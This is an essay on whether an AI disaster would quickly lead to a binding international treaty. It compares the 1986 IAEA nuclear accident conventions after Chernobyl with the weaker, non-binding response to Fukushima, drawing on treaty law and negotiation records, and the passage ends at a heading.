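# Would an AI disaster lead to a rapid international treaty, as Chernobyl did?

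## What would count as a Chernobyl-style response

On 26 April 1986, a reactor exploded at the Chernobyl nuclear power plant in Soviet Ukraine, and the wind carried radioactive material over much of Europe. Five months later, on 26 September, states meeting in Vienna adopted two binding treaties. The Early Notification Convention obliges a state to report a nuclear accident that may affect other states, and the Assistance Convention sets out how states request and give help after one. Multilateral treaties usually take years, and the speed of these two has made Chernobyl a common example in discussions of artificial intelligence (AI). Some researchers and executives expect governments to wait until AI causes a disaster and then act.

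NDTV's *"Chernobyl-Scale Disaster" Warning In AI Guru Stuart Russell's Note To World* reports remarks made in New Delhi in February 2026 by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who co-wrote a standard AI textbook. Russell said that nearly all the heads of the leading AI companies had admitted an enormous risk to humanity. He said that one of them, whom he did not name, had privately called a Chernobyl-scale disaster the best case, because it would push governments into regulating.

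Gardels's *AI Has Already Entered The 'Loss Of Control' Transition* quotes at length from a podcast interview in which Russell later gave the executive's reasoning. The executive does not expect governments to step in before such a disaster. He considers a Chernobyl-style disaster the best case only because he expects a much bigger, perhaps irreversible, catastrophe later if governments never step in.

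Russell argues that AI companies need a disaster to stop them, even though their own heads are afraid, because they are competing with each other. According to *Big Tech execs playing 'Russian roulette' in the AI arms race* (Bove, 2026), he said in Delhi that each of the main chief executives wants to "disarm" but cannot do it alone, because rivals would take the company's place and investors would remove its chief executive. In the podcast he added that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both said they would stop only if everyone else did.

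This is weak evidence. Russell is reporting what one executive told him in private, and the executive was only predicting what governments would do. The remark was also about regulation in general, which could mean a national law. But the reasoning about competition suggests that a national law would not be enough. If a company cannot stop because its rivals would overtake it, a country that restrains its own companies faces the same problem with other countries. The claim to test is therefore that a disaster would quickly lead states to a binding international agreement.

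Chernobyl is evidence about how governments might respond to an AI disaster, not about how likely one is, though people often confuse the two questions. *AI Godfather Says to Get Ready for a Chernobyl-Style "Blackout"* (Landymore, 2026) reports a forecast by Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on neural networks: "Either later this year or next year we'll see Chernobyl". He means an AI-driven attack on energy systems that brings down power grids or the world financial system for an extended period, which he thinks may be enough to make people pay attention. A blackout could happen without having that effect. Hinton himself said that the people who would take notice were world leaders "other than Trump", and an AI agreement without the United States would leave out many of the leading developers.

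### How a treaty comes to bind a state

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is an intergovernmental body in Vienna that promotes civilian uses of nuclear energy and checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Its member states meet in a General Conference, which adopted the 1986 conventions in a special session.

Adoption is an early step. The United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide* defines it as the formal act that fixes the form and content of a treaty's text. Adoption alone places no obligations on any state. States then sign, and for most large treaties a signature shows only that a state intends to continue, though the state must not defeat the treaty's purpose in the meantime. A state normally ratifies a treaty to give its consent to be bound. According to the IAEA's *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms*, the time between signing and ratifying allows a government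 to win approval at home and pass any laws the treaty requires. A state that never signed can often join later by accession.

The last step is entry into force. A treaty usually takes effect only after a set number of states have consented to it, and some treaties also require that particular kinds of state be among them. Even then, it binds only the states that have consented.

Treaties can take many years to enter into force. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which contains the rules for this process, dates from 1969 and entered into force in 1980. A companion treaty of 1986, on agreements with international organisations, had not entered into force when the United Nations published its guide in 1999. According to the IAEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*, the Early Notification Convention, also from 1986, entered into force on 27 October that year,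 31 days after adoption.

The drafters had made rapid entry into force easy. The Centre for International Law's *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986) reproduces the full text, which required only three states to consent, followed by a thirty-day wait. A state could consent by signature alone, so a government with the authority to do so could bind its country immediately. Since the convention entered into force on 27 October, the third state must have consented within about a day of the opening for signature, which left hardly any time for a parliament to ratify it. A state that needed longer could declare that it would apply the convention provisionally.

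Governments also make many agreements that are not legally binding. An agreement is binding if the participants intended it to create legal rights and duties, and its title is not a reliable sign of this. The 1984 Joint Declaration between Britain and China on Hong Kong is a treaty, but the United Nations guide cites the 1992 Rio Declaration as a text in which states meant only to declare aspirations.

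The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, is trying to clarify the boundary between binding and non-binding agreements. Fife (2026), in *Non-Legally Binding International Agreements*, presented its drafting committee's provisional definition of a non-binding agreement as a written agreement between states or international organisations that "as such does not create any rights or obligations" or other binding effects under international law. A clause saying that the agreement is not binding normally settles the question, but other provisions can contradict it, so lawyers have to read each agreement as a whole. The committee also noted that such agreements can still have legal relevance, for instance in interpreting a treaty.

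If every leading AI developer signed a joint safety pledge the week after a disaster, the pledge might matter a good deal in practice, but it would be neither a treaty nor a non-binding agreement between states. Only states and international organisations can conclude a treaty, and the committee deliberately avoided wording that might have brought private entities into its definition.

### Warning shots and policy windows

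Russell's executive had in mind the kind of event that AI governance researchers call a warning shot. A warning shot falls short of global catastrophe but makes a larger future danger clear to governments and the public. It can be a scientific finding rather than an accident, like the 1985 discovery of the ozone hole over Antarctica, which alarmed governments.

The political scientist John Kingdon proposed an explanation for why some alarms lead to new policy and others fade. He described three processes that develop more or less independently: officials come to recognise a problem, specialists work out solutions (often years before anyone in power wants them), and the politics shift with elections, public mood and the positions of organised interests. Occasionally all three coincide, and a large change becomes possible for a short period, which Kingdon called a policy window. Someone has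 to use the window while it is open, typically a person or group that has been promoting a proposal for some time.

In the ozone case, several conditions favored a treaty at once. The ozone hole made the problem hard to deny. States already had a framework convention from 1985 to which they could attach specific limits, and industry was working on substitutes for the chemicals responsible. DuPont, a major manufacturer of those chemicals, dropped its opposition to international limits, and the Reagan administration backed a strong agreement. States adopted the Montreal Protocol in 1987.

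The executive's argument covers only one of Kingdon's three parts. A disaster can supply the problem and may shift the politics, but it does not produce a workable proposal. Kingdon's scheme is also hard to apply to treaties because he developed it from policymaking in the United States federal government, where one legislature and one president can act together. A treaty needs policy windows to open in several countries at about the same time, and their governments may see the same event quite differently. The historical record is needed to identify the circumstances that made this possible in 1986 and were missing after other disasters.

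### Four measures

An open window does not determine how much comes through it. After a disaster governments nearly always do something, and a loose enough standard would count any summit statement as a success. Four measures give a stricter test:

- Does the response bind? It does if it creates legal duties for the states that join. A declaration, guideline or action plan does not.
- How many days did it take? The count runs from the event to the adoption of a text, with entry into force as a second figure. If the event stays hidden at first, the count starts when it becomes public.
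- Did the states that matter join? These are the states whose conduct the agreement has to change. For nuclear accidents they are the states with reactors, and in 1986 the Soviet Union above all. For advanced AI they are the states that host the leading developers, chiefly the United States and China.
- How much does it oblige them to do? Duties run from reporting an accident, through meeting a safety standard, to giving up an activity and letting others verify it.

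The Early Notification Convention does very well on the first two criteria. It is legally binding, and it was adopted 153 days after the explosion and entered into force 184 days after it.

Membership needs more care, because any three states could bring the early notification convention into force, so its entry into force doesn't show which states had joined. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's page *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* lists 136 parties, including four international organisations. That is broad participation, but it took decades to build. Kyrgyzstan joined only in September 2025, according to the convention's entry in the Verdragenbank, the Dutch government's treaty database. Counting parties forty years later makes the original response look broader than it was, so it is more useful to ask which important states joined early.

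The convention requires rather little on the last measure. A state that has an accident must "forthwith" notify the IAEA and the countries that the accident may physically affect. It must then promptly share what it knows about the cause, the release, the weather and the protective steps it is taking. These duties apply only if radioactive material has crossed or may cross a border and could be significant for another state's radiological safety. The text sets no numerical threshold for significance, so in practice the state with the accident makes the first judgement. The list of covered facilities and activities does not include nuclear weapons, and states "may" notify others of accidents outside the mandatory scope but do not have to.

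The IAEA's main task under the convention is to forward the information it receives, and it gains no power to inspect the site. The convention does not require anyone to build a safer reactor, close a dangerous one or pay for the damage. A party can refuse to have disputes settled by compulsory arbitration or the International Court of Justice, as Uzbekistan did in 2025, and it can withdraw with a year's notice.

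The convention still had value because it committed governments to give the early warning that the Soviet Union's neighbours had lacked, and they could agree on that quickly. But calling it "fast and binding" leaves out most of what a reader would want to know. Other responses also did well on some measures and poorly on others. After the Fukushima accident of 2011, the IAEA's members adopted an action plan in about six months, but it was not binding. The Convention on Nuclear Safety covers the safety of the plants themselves, but it dates from 1994, eight years after Chernobyl, and relies mainly on peer review among states.

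If states copied the Early Notification Convention after an AI disaster, and did it in 153 days, the government of the country where the system was developed would have to tell others promptly which system was involved, what had gone wrong and what it expected to happen next. That information would help a neighbouring country whose power grid was failing, but developers could go on training more powerful models as before, with the same rivals and investors. According to Russell, the chief executives say they want everyone to stop together. For that, governments would have to forbid a very profitable activity and accept checks on whether they had done so, neither of which the Early Notification Convention required.

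## How two conventions were concluded in five months

The Chernobyl accident began with a safety test of how long Unit 4's turbines would keep powering the main cooling pumps after the plant lost its electricity supply. Stephen Burns, a former chairman of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, describes the accident in an article for the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency (2022). The operators had disabled the automatic shutdown mechanisms before the test, and the reactor became extremely unstable. When they began to shut it down, the control rods caused a power surge as they entered the core. A steam explosion sent radioactive material into the air, a second explosion threw out graphite and other fragments, and large releases continued for about ten days.

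Most of the radioactive material fell near the plant, but the wind carried some as far as Scandinavia. The first sign of the accident abroad came from Sweden, where instruments detected raised radiation before the Soviet government had informed other countries. According to The Japan Times, the Soviet government first publicly acknowledged the accident on 28 April Moscow time (29 April in Japan), giving very few details. The conventions were adopted 153 days after the explosion and 151 days after that acknowledgement.

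The Soviet government continued to give information late or not at all, and it said that no release harmful to other states had occurred. In the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *International Nuclear Law in the Post-Chernobyl Period* (2006), the nuclear law specialist Norbert Pelzer finds it very hard to identify a legal duty that the Soviet Union had broken by its silence. Other states could appeal to the vague principle of good neighbourliness or to a 1979 convention on air pollution that may not cover radioactivity.

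### From the first call to entry into force

Calls for a treaty came within days. On 5 May, the G7 leaders and representatives of the European Community, meeting in Tokyo, issued a joint *Statement on the Implications of the Chernobyl Nuclear Accident* (IAEA, 1986), which the IAEA circulated to its members at Japan's request. The leaders urged states to draft a convention on reporting nuclear accidents "with the least possible delay". They named the IAEA's existing guidelines as a starting point.

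On 15 May 1986, Austria's chancellor, Fred Sinowatz, proposed two conventions, one on early notification and one on assistance, according to the IAEA's *Record of the First Plenary Meeting* (1987), which misprints the year as 1985. An IAEA document of 20 May contains a statement by the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, calling for an international regime for the safe development of nuclear energy. On 21 May, the IAEA's Board of Governors, a group of member states that directs the agency's work between General Conferences, decided to convene government experts to draft both treaties.

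| Date | Days after the explosion | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 5 May 1986 | 9 | G7 leaders ask for a convention |
| 21 May | 25 | IAEA Board decides to convene experts |
| 21 July | 86 | Experts begin work in Vienna |
| 15 August | 111 | Experts agree on both texts |
| 22 September | 149 | Board commends the texts to member states |
| 26 September | 153 | General Conference adopts both conventions |
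| 27 October | 184 | Early Notification Convention enters into force |
| 26 February 1987 | 306 | Assistance Convention enters into force |

The negotiation took a small part of this time. Watanabe writes in *Multilateral conventions*, a 1987 IAEA overview, that the conventions were drafted "within five weeks". The Board's report to the special session, the IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986), gives the dates of the experts' meeting as 21 July to 15 August, just under four weeks. Experts from 62 states and representatives of ten international organisations attended.

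The General Conference adopted both texts six weeks later, at a special session. Its rules required such a session to open within 90 days of the Board's request for one. The Board preferred to hold it immediately before the regular annual session, for administrative and practical reasons, so the conference suspended the rule. Governments could probably have adopted the conventions a little sooner if they had been in more of a hurry.

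By 18 August 1987, according to Watanabe, 68 states had signed or ratified the Early Notification Convention. They included the United States, China, Britain, France and the Soviet Union, whose silence had caused the problem. The list covers most states with large nuclear programmes, but it does not separate signatures from ratifications, so it shows political support and not how many of the 68 were already bound by the treaty.

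### The earlier attempts

The experts could work quickly because much of their material predated Chernobyl. States had discussed emergency assistance within the IAEA since 1958, a year after its founding. The first result was a regional assistance agreement that Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden signed with the IAEA in 1963.

In the mid-1960s the IAEA worked on a wider agreement, a draft multilateral treaty on emergency assistance. Three of its lawyers, Johan Rautenbach, Wolfram Tonhauser and Anthony Wetherall, write in the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency compendium that the agency eventually judged the treaty unattainable, citing a Board meeting of February 1967. Also in 1967, the IAEA circulated model agreements that two or more states could adapt. Some European governments signed bilateral agreements on notification and assistance from 1977 on.

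The idea of a treaty returned after the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979. The Netherlands, Sweden and the United States proposed that the IAEA convene government representatives to prepare a convention on nuclear safety co-operation and mutual emergency assistance. An expert group met for five days in the summer of 1982. Its members saw the benefit of a binding agreement but expected the negotiation to take time, so they chose to write advisory norms first, which might serve as the basis of a treaty at some later stage. That stage came seven years after Three Mile Island, though the three lawyers mistakenly give the interval as seventeen.

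This decision produced two sets of guidelines, which the IAEA published as information circulars:

- INFCIRC/310 (1984) set out how states could arrange to help each other after a nuclear accident or other radiological emergency.
- INFCIRC/321 (1985) covered which events a state should report, and how neighbours could plan and share information for a release that crosses a border.

Neither set of guidelines was binding. States could use them as models for agreements with their neighbours or ignore them. But each corresponded to a convention that governments would want a year or two later. When the experts arrived in July 1986, the IAEA's secretariat gave them a working draft of each treaty. According to Pelzer, the assistance draft was drawn directly from the 1984 guidelines, and the experts received the notification draft together with the 1985 guidelines.

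In Kingdon's terms, specialists had a solution ready before the politics changed. The guidelines deserve only part of the credit, though. The wish for a treaty was almost as old as the IAEA, and two earlier attempts had produced only models and advice. In 1982 member states expected a convention to take too long, yet four years later their experts drafted two in under four weeks. The guidelines cannot explain that change of attitude, but without them, equally willing states would have had much less to build on.

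### Four weeks in Vienna

The experts divided into working groups under a Dutch ambassador, L.H.J.B. van Gorkom. They struggled most with Article 1 of the notification treaty, which set out the accidents it would cover, and settled it only on the last day.

The main dispute was over whether the treaty should cover nuclear weapons. Iran wanted it to cover accidents with weapons and weapon tests by name. A group that included Argentina, France, India and Japan proposed covering any nuclear accident on a state's territory or under its control, without listing facilities. The United States wanted the treaty to focus on reactors and fuel facilities. Its expert said that until the day before, his instructions had been to oppose any inclusion of weapons activities, "whether implicit or explicit", for national security reasons.

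Van Gorkom consulted the nuclear-weapon states and those who had made the competing proposals, and produced a single additional sentence. It became Article 3, under which states "may notify" others of accidents outside Article 1. The wording does not mention weapons, so the United States could accept it, and it gave states that wanted wider coverage some recognition that such accidents also called for a warning.

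The IAEA record shows that the treaty was binding for civil accidents and that the nuclear-weapon states added voluntary commitments for the most secret ones. The US expert said that his government would, as national policy, give notice of any accident with possible cross-border effects. China was prepared to report accidents with nuclear weapons, and Britain said it intended to do so. The Soviet expert said that the new article created the conditions for his country to do the same. Van Gorkom asked them all to confirm these policies at the special session in September.

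Italy objected to a different part of Article 1. With Austria and Switzerland, it had proposed that a state should also have to give notice whenever an accident led it to take emergency measures for its own population. This test would have been easy to apply, because other governments can usually see an evacuation. Some experts replied that the proposal exceeded the Board's mandate. The Italian expert disagreed and reserved his country's position on the scope of the treaty until September. He could not accept a duty that applied only if the accident state judged that the accident had both crossed a border and mattered for radiological safety there.

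The group nevertheless sent both texts to the Board by consensus. Italy is listed as having signed or ratified by August 1987, despite its objection.

### The Early Notification Convention, article by article

The convention applies to accidents at six kinds of facility or activity: any nuclear reactor "wherever located", plants that make or reprocess fuel, radioactive waste sites, transport, medical and industrial radioisotopes, and radioactive power sources in spacecraft. Berthold Moser, a lawyer whose 1989 commentary appears in the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency compendium, notes that the use may be civil or military. A reactor on a naval vessel therefore counts, but a warhead does not. If a privately owned plant has an accident, the state with jurisdiction or control over it must still give notice.

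The duty applies when a release could harm another state's radiological safety, whether the release has happened or is only likely. The treaty can therefore apply before any damage occurs, as it must to work as a warning.

The remaining articles are mostly practical:

- **Notification (Article 2).** The state can notify the countries at risk directly or through the IAEA. Moser recommends doing both in urgent cases, because the relay through Vienna costs time.
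- **Relay (Article 4).** The IAEA must pass a notification on to every state that the accident may physically affect, including states that belong neither to the convention nor to the IAEA.
- **Information (Article 5).** The text lists eight kinds of data, but the state owes only what is available to it at the time. It must send updates at appropriate intervals. Recipients may use the information freely unless the sender gave it in confidence.
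- **Questions (Article 6).** An affected party can ask for more, and the accident state must answer promptly "as far as is reasonably practicable".
- **Contact points (Article 7).** Each party names an authority that can send and receive notifications, and both the parties and the IAEA must keep a contact point available at all times.
- **Monitoring (Article 8).** A party without nuclear activities that borders on a nuclear state outside the convention can ask the IAEA to study a radiation monitoring system for it.
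- **Disputes (Article 11).** The compulsory procedure begins only if consultations have not settled the matter within a year, and Moser reports that a number of states opted out of it when they signed.

Article 7 is perhaps the most useful of these, though it requires little more than that each state name a point of contact. In April 1986, a government that wanted to know what had happened had no assured way to ask. Article 8 covers the case where a state stays outside the treaty and does not report an accident, so its neighbours need their own radiation monitors.

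The convention's main weakness is in Article 1, which Pelzer reads as letting the state where an accident happens decide whether a release has occurred and whether it matters to anyone else. The Soviet Union maintained in 1986 that there had been no release with harmful effects abroad. Pelzer argues that if the convention had been in force, Moscow would probably have given no notice and would still have complied with the text. He considers the convention's obligations to be "for the willing only", who would probably have told their neighbours anyway.

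Pelzer may concede too much to the accident state. Article 1 does not specify who decides whether an accident meets its test, which depends on what the accident may do, not on what a government believes about it. If a state kept silent about a second Chernobyl, other parties could accuse it of breaking its word, which they could not easily have done in 1986. But they could do so only afterwards. While a warning is still useful, only the accident state has the plant's instruments and records, and the dispute procedure is far too slow to obtain them. The practical result is therefore close to the one Pelzer describes, and the Italian expert had read the article the same way before it was adopted.

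Moser is more favourable, calling the two conventions a considerable advance on the previous legal position. His main complaint is about weapons. He regards the voluntary wording of Article 3 as a regrettable omission and attributes it to the refusal of nuclear-weapon states to accept international rules for their military sector. India made the same complaint when it signed.

### The Assistance Convention

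The Assistance Convention deals with problems that would otherwise hold up foreign help during an emergency. A state that needs help may ask another party or the IAEA for it, whether or not the accident happened on its territory. The requesting state directs the work within its borders and must protect the foreign staff and their equipment. Foreign helpers are immune from arrest and legal proceedings for what they do as part of the work, and the requesting state takes over most claims for damage they cause. States also tell the IAEA in advance, as far as they can, which experts and materials they could supply.

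But no party has to send help. A party that receives a request must only "promptly decide" whether it is in a position to assist, and then report its decision. The IAEA secretariat's working draft went slightly further, requiring a state to use its "best endeavours" to assist within its capabilities. Hans Blix, the IAEA's director general, told the experts as their meeting opened that this was a genuine obligation but did not go very far. The experts removed it anyway. Pelzer observes that a state can ask for help, and another can consider the request, without any treaty.

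Moser also found that the convention covers a "radiological emergency" as well as a nuclear accident, but does not define the term. It could include the effects of nuclear weapons on a state's population, or exclude them because the IAEA deals with peaceful uses. He recommended an amendment to clarify this.

Pelzer nevertheless defends both conventions as the most that was achievable. Sixty-two states had to agree during the Cold War on a subject that many considered highly sensitive, and larger negotiations tend to produce vaguer texts. Both treaties also encourage neighbours to make more specific agreements, and many have done so. This is a fair defence of the negotiators, but it also means that the speed of 1986 is evidence only of how quickly states can conclude agreements about as strong as these.

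### Why governments wanted the conventions

The Soviet Union had a reputation to repair, because the G7 leaders had publicly stated that every country must give prompt and complete information about nuclear accidents and that the Soviet Union had not done so. It then quickly began to cooperate. About a week after the explosion, it invited Blix and two nuclear experts, who visited Kiev and saw the damaged plant from the air, and it agreed to supply information for an analysis at the IAEA. In August, more than 500 specialists met in Vienna for a week to hear a Soviet report, which Blix described to the special session as comprehensive and very frank.

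Gorbachev's call for an international regime fits this change. By proposing one, the Soviet government became a sponsor of the new rules as well as the reason for them. The conventions also required little of it, because they dealt with future accidents, imposed no penalty for Chernobyl, and gave foreign inspectors no right to enter a plant. This is an inference from the government's actions, not its internal papers, but little in those actions contradicts it.

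Neighbouring countries were alarmed, and some wanted much more than the conventions gave them. Austrians had rejected nuclear power in a 1978 referendum, and radioactive material from another country's reactor had now reached central Europe. Austria's foreign minister, Peter Jankowitsch, told the special session that no country could keep treating the siting and construction of its nuclear plants as solely its own concern. According to the IAEA record, he asked for binding safety standards that the agency's specialists could verify, consultation with neighbours before a state built a plant, and an agreement to compensate victims abroad. He called the two conventions a first step in the right direction.

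Countries that depended on nuclear power had a different reason to support the same texts. The evidence is best for Japan, which chaired the G7 summit. Declassified diplomatic records described by The Japan Times include a secret government plan of 1 May 1986 for responding to the accident. The plan centred on "reaffirming the necessity" of nuclear power and also aimed for an international system for sharing information about accidents. Two days earlier, the Foreign Ministry had warned in a cable that the accident could gravely affect Japan's nuclear energy policy.

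The plan guided the Japanese delegation at the summit. Drafters deleted references to "radiation" and to "concerns" about the accident from the G7 statement, and the published version described nuclear power as an increasingly widely used energy source. The leaders also declared that each of their countries met exacting standards. The day after the summit adopted the statement, a Japanese government agency assured power companies that it would continue to promote nuclear power and told them not to show its memorandum to the press.

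The Chernobyl reactor's unusual design made it easier to present the accident as a Soviet failure. The reactor used graphite to slow down neutrons, and graphite can burn. Moser points out that it also lacked the steel and concrete containment that was standard in countries such as France and West Germany. Western governments could therefore treat secrecy as the international problem and leave reactor safety to the Soviet Union.

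Others shared Japan's motive. The Italian expert argued for a stronger notification duty partly on the grounds that his government could hardly go on developing nuclear power without public support. Gorbachev had said that it was impossible to imagine a world economy without nuclear power, and Blix devoted much of his speech to the dangers of coal and oil. Nuclear states could support an early-warning treaty to reassure the public, while anti-nuclear Austria could support it as the beginning of outside control. They did not have to agree about the future of nuclear energy, because the terms of the two conventions did not depend on it.

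### What governments postponed

Governments left rules on building and running reactors out of the conventions. In September 1986 Blix told the special session why these would take longer. States had long needed common safety rules for ships and aircraft, which share the same seas and airspace. But a nuclear plant stays on one state's territory, and states had co-operated on its safety mainly through recommendations. The IAEA's many safety standards did not bind states, though some countries had written them into national law. Reactor types and local conditions also varied, which made uniform rules hard to write. Blix still thought states should seriously consider some basic mandatory rules.

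Pelzer adds a political reason in the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency compendium. Governments were likely to see international licensing rules as interference with their sovereignty, because nuclear power supplied a large share of some countries' energy and demonstrated their technical ability. He knew of no serious effort before Chernobyl to make technical standards for plant safety compulsory. Cameron (1988), in *Nuclear Safety After Chernobyl*, had already seen the same attitude in the 1986 conventions. He thought they were a considerable achievement, but also a sign of how determined states were to keep national control of nuclear matters.

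The Convention on Nuclear Safety did not open for signature until September 1994, and it entered into force in October 1996, ten and a half years after the Chernobyl accident. A related convention on spent fuel and radioactive waste followed in 1997. Even then, states would accept only treaties that set out general principles and relied on encouragement, without an international body to license or control their plants.

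Reforming the liability rules, which determine who pays for nuclear damage, took longer still. Two treaty systems already existed in 1986, but the Soviet Union belonged to neither. States linked the two systems through a protocol in 1988. In 1997 they revised one of them and adopted a new convention on supplementary compensation, which took effect only in 2015. The other system's members finished their revision in 2004, and it took effect in 2022, nearly 36 years after the explosion.

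## Which conditions separate Chernobyl from Fukushima and other disasters

On 11 March 2011, a magnitude 9.0 earthquake struck north-eastern Japan, and a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power plant. Three of the plant's six reactors were running. They shut down automatically, but their fuel kept producing heat, and the plant had lost its grid connection and all but one of its emergency generators. *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident* (Burns, 2012) reports that one reactor lost adequate cooling within hours, another within 36 hours and the last within 71. The fuel overheated in all three, and hydrogen explosions damaged buildings and equipment. More than 160,000 people fled nearby towns, according to The Japan Times (2015).

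Fukushima and Chernobyl both have the highest rating on the international scale for nuclear accidents. After each accident, governments took the matter to the IAEA and agreed on a response in about half a year, but the response to Fukushima was not a treaty.

### The Action Plan of 2011

The parties to the Convention on Nuclear Safety already had a review meeting scheduled for April 2011, and they used it to arrange an extra meeting on the accident for August 2012. Ministers met at the IAEA in June 2011 and asked for an action plan. The Board of Governors approved one on 13 September, and on 22 September the IAEA (2011) announced that its General Conference had endorsed it unanimously. That was 195 days after the earthquake, only six weeks longer than states had needed for the two conventions of 1986, but governments would accept much less this time.

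Yukiya Amano, the IAEA's director general, had proposed stronger measures, including mandatory peer reviews, in which foreign experts examine a country's plants, and inspections of a tenth of the world's plants within three years. According to AFP's *Post-Fukushima UN 'action plan' approved* (2011), diplomats said that members had weakened these ideas mostly under US pressure, and some also blamed China. The final plan only encouraged countries to reassess their plants and invite more foreign experts. Switzerland called it "a considerable step backwards" from what many states had wanted in June. The US ambassador replied that countries should first complete assessments at home and use the instruments they already had.

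According to *A Failed Effort to Toughen Nuclear Safety Standards* (Hibbs 2015), Russia and Switzerland proposed compulsory reviews and safety standards right after the Fukushima accident. China, India and the United States rejected the proposals as an intrusion on their sovereignty. Governments had left reactor safety out of the 1986 conventions for much the same reason.

Much safety work happened anyway. Burns describes European "stress tests" of how well 152 reactors could withstand earthquakes, floods and a loss of power. In March 2012 the US regulator ordered plant owners to protect their emergency equipment better and to install new instruments in spent fuel pools. Much of this work began before the Action Plan existed. European leaders had called for the tests two weeks after the accident, and a US task force had made its recommendations by July. National regulators could act without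 an international agreement, which may have made one seem less urgent.

### The Swiss amendment

Switzerland tried again in December 2013, proposing an amendment to the Convention on Nuclear Safety. The text, given in the IAEA's *Summary Report* (2015), would have required states to design and build plants to prevent accidents and, if one happened anyway, to avoid releases that contaminate land outside the site for a long time. The dispute was over the last sentence, which said that "these objectives shall also be applied to existing plants".

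Few countries objected to the rule for new reactors, according to Hibbs. Countries with older reactors, above all the United States, argued that they would have to close them because modern safety features would cost too much or not fit. European governments had long required owners to upgrade their plants, and highly regulated electricity markets had made the cost bearable. American plants faced more competition, and US regulators preferred cheaper measures that they considered effective. Bloomberg's *Swiss Abandon Nuclear-Safety Push Amid U.S.-Russian Opposition* reported that more than half of the world's 438 reactors were at least 30 years old. Russia, which had wanted compulsory standards in 2011, was now among the opponents.

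Some reactor designs hold molten fuel inside the reactor vessel during a severe accident, and others catch it in a structure outside. Hibbs writes that manufacturers urged their governments to make sure the new rules would not rule out their own design or favour a competitor's.

In April 2014 two-thirds of the parties present and voting agreed to hold a diplomatic conference on the Swiss amendment. The working group that prepared the conference agreed that it should proceed by consensus, which meant a few states could block the amendment. The conference met for one day, on 9 February 2015, nearly four years after the Fukushima accident. The parties could not agree on the amendment and instead adopted the non-binding Vienna Declaration on Nuclear Safety.

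The declaration keeps most of the Swiss aim for new plants. For existing ones, it calls for regular safety assessments and "reasonably practicable or achievable" improvements. The parties also agreed to cover these principles in the national reports they submit for review.

Bloomberg quoted Hans Wanner, the head of Switzerland's nuclear regulator, ENSI, as saying that the initiative had not achieved its goal of improving nuclear safety worldwide and that the resistance was mainly political. But in ENSI's own announcement, *International community adopts Swiss idea for improving nuclear power plant safety*, he called the result a success. Hibbs quotes the French regulator's judgement, which is more useful here, that the declaration did not strengthen any state's legal obligations.

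The Japan Times reported that opponents also argued an amendment would get stuck in national parliaments. This was a real risk, because three-quarters of the convention's 77 parties, or 58 states, would have had to approve or ratify it before it took effect. Hibbs cites a 2005 amendment to the treaty on protecting nuclear material, which was still not in force ten years later. It took effect in 2016. The Early Notification Convention had needed only three states. A new treaty can therefore take effect much faster than an amendment to an old one.

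### What the two accidents can prove

Fukushima alarmed Japan's neighbours but harmed them far less than Chernobyl harmed the Soviet Union's, a difference people often point to when comparing the accidents. *Fukushima*, by the World Nuclear Association, an industry body, puts the radioactive release at about 15 per cent of Chernobyl's, based on an estimate by Japan's regulator. About 80 per cent of it fell on the Pacific Ocean, according to Nuclear Engineering International. A United Nations scientific committee found that people outside Japan received an average dose of less than 0.01 millisieverts in the first year, according to *UNSCEAR 2013 Report (6/9) Assessment of Public Exposure Doses*, from Japan's Ministry of the Environment. The average person receives about 2.4 millisieverts a year from natural sources.

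However, the law had also changed. *Nuclear Accidents and International Law* (Gioia, 2012) attributes most of the binding rules on nuclear accidents to Chernobyl. By 2011 states had treaties on notification, assistance, plant safety and radioactive waste. Burns concluded that Fukushima had revealed "not a gap in principles" but a need to apply the existing ones more carefully. Japan had reported in 2010 that it was implementing the Convention on Nuclear Safety, but Hibbs thinks that in hindsight it fell short of the convention's rules on independent regulators and the siting of plants. It was much less obvious what a new treaty would add after Fukushima than in 1986, when governments could point to a missing rule and write it.

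Reformers also asked for different things after the two accidents. The 1986 conventions required little of governments, while the Swiss amendment proposed after Fukushima might have forced reactors to close. The amendment is better compared with the effort to regulate plant safety after Chernobyl, which took eight years and produced a treaty of general principles. The two accidents then look rather alike, since neither made governments accept strict international rules for existing reactors.

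Fukushima's reactors used a General Electric design, and Burns notes that the United States and other countries were running similar ones. Other governments therefore could not blame an unusual design, as they had after Chernobyl, and strict new rules would have applied to their own plants.

Any of these differences could explain why Chernobyl led to treaties and Fukushima did not, and two accidents are too few to show which differences mattered.

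### Seven conditions

The Option Space, an online publication on the geopolitics of AI, compared several disasters in an essay written after the WHO's Pandemic Agreement of 2025. It asks when a warning shot leads to an international agreement, and it proposes five conditions:

- **An existing institution.** A body with technical knowledge and enough standing can bring rival governments together and draft a treaty quickly.
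- **Clear attribution.** The evidence leaves little doubt about what caused the harm.
- **Cross-border harm.** Several states suffer direct damage, so they share an interest in preventing more.
- **Political alignment.** The interests of the states that matter are close enough to overcome the usual obstacles, such as rivalry between great powers.
- **Available solutions.** Governments can use a technical remedy or a ready text that already exists.

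The nuclear accidents suggest two more:

- **Visibility.** Other governments can tell that something serious has happened, even if those responsible say nothing. In 1986 Swedish radiation detectors revealed the accident, and in 2011 television cameras filmed the explosions.
- **A state that answers for the accident.** A government treats the accident as its own, explains it to others and takes part in the negotiations. This is a political role, and it does not depend on the state having broken international law.

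Both nuclear accidents met these last two conditions, so comparing them cannot show how much either condition matters. They met the second despite having very different operators. The Soviet state owned Chernobyl, while a private company, TEPCO, ran Fukushima, but the Japanese government still wrote the official report on the Fukushima accident for the IAEA's ministerial conference in June 2011. Other disasters lacked one or both conditions.

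### Three Mile Island, the ozone hole and COVID-19

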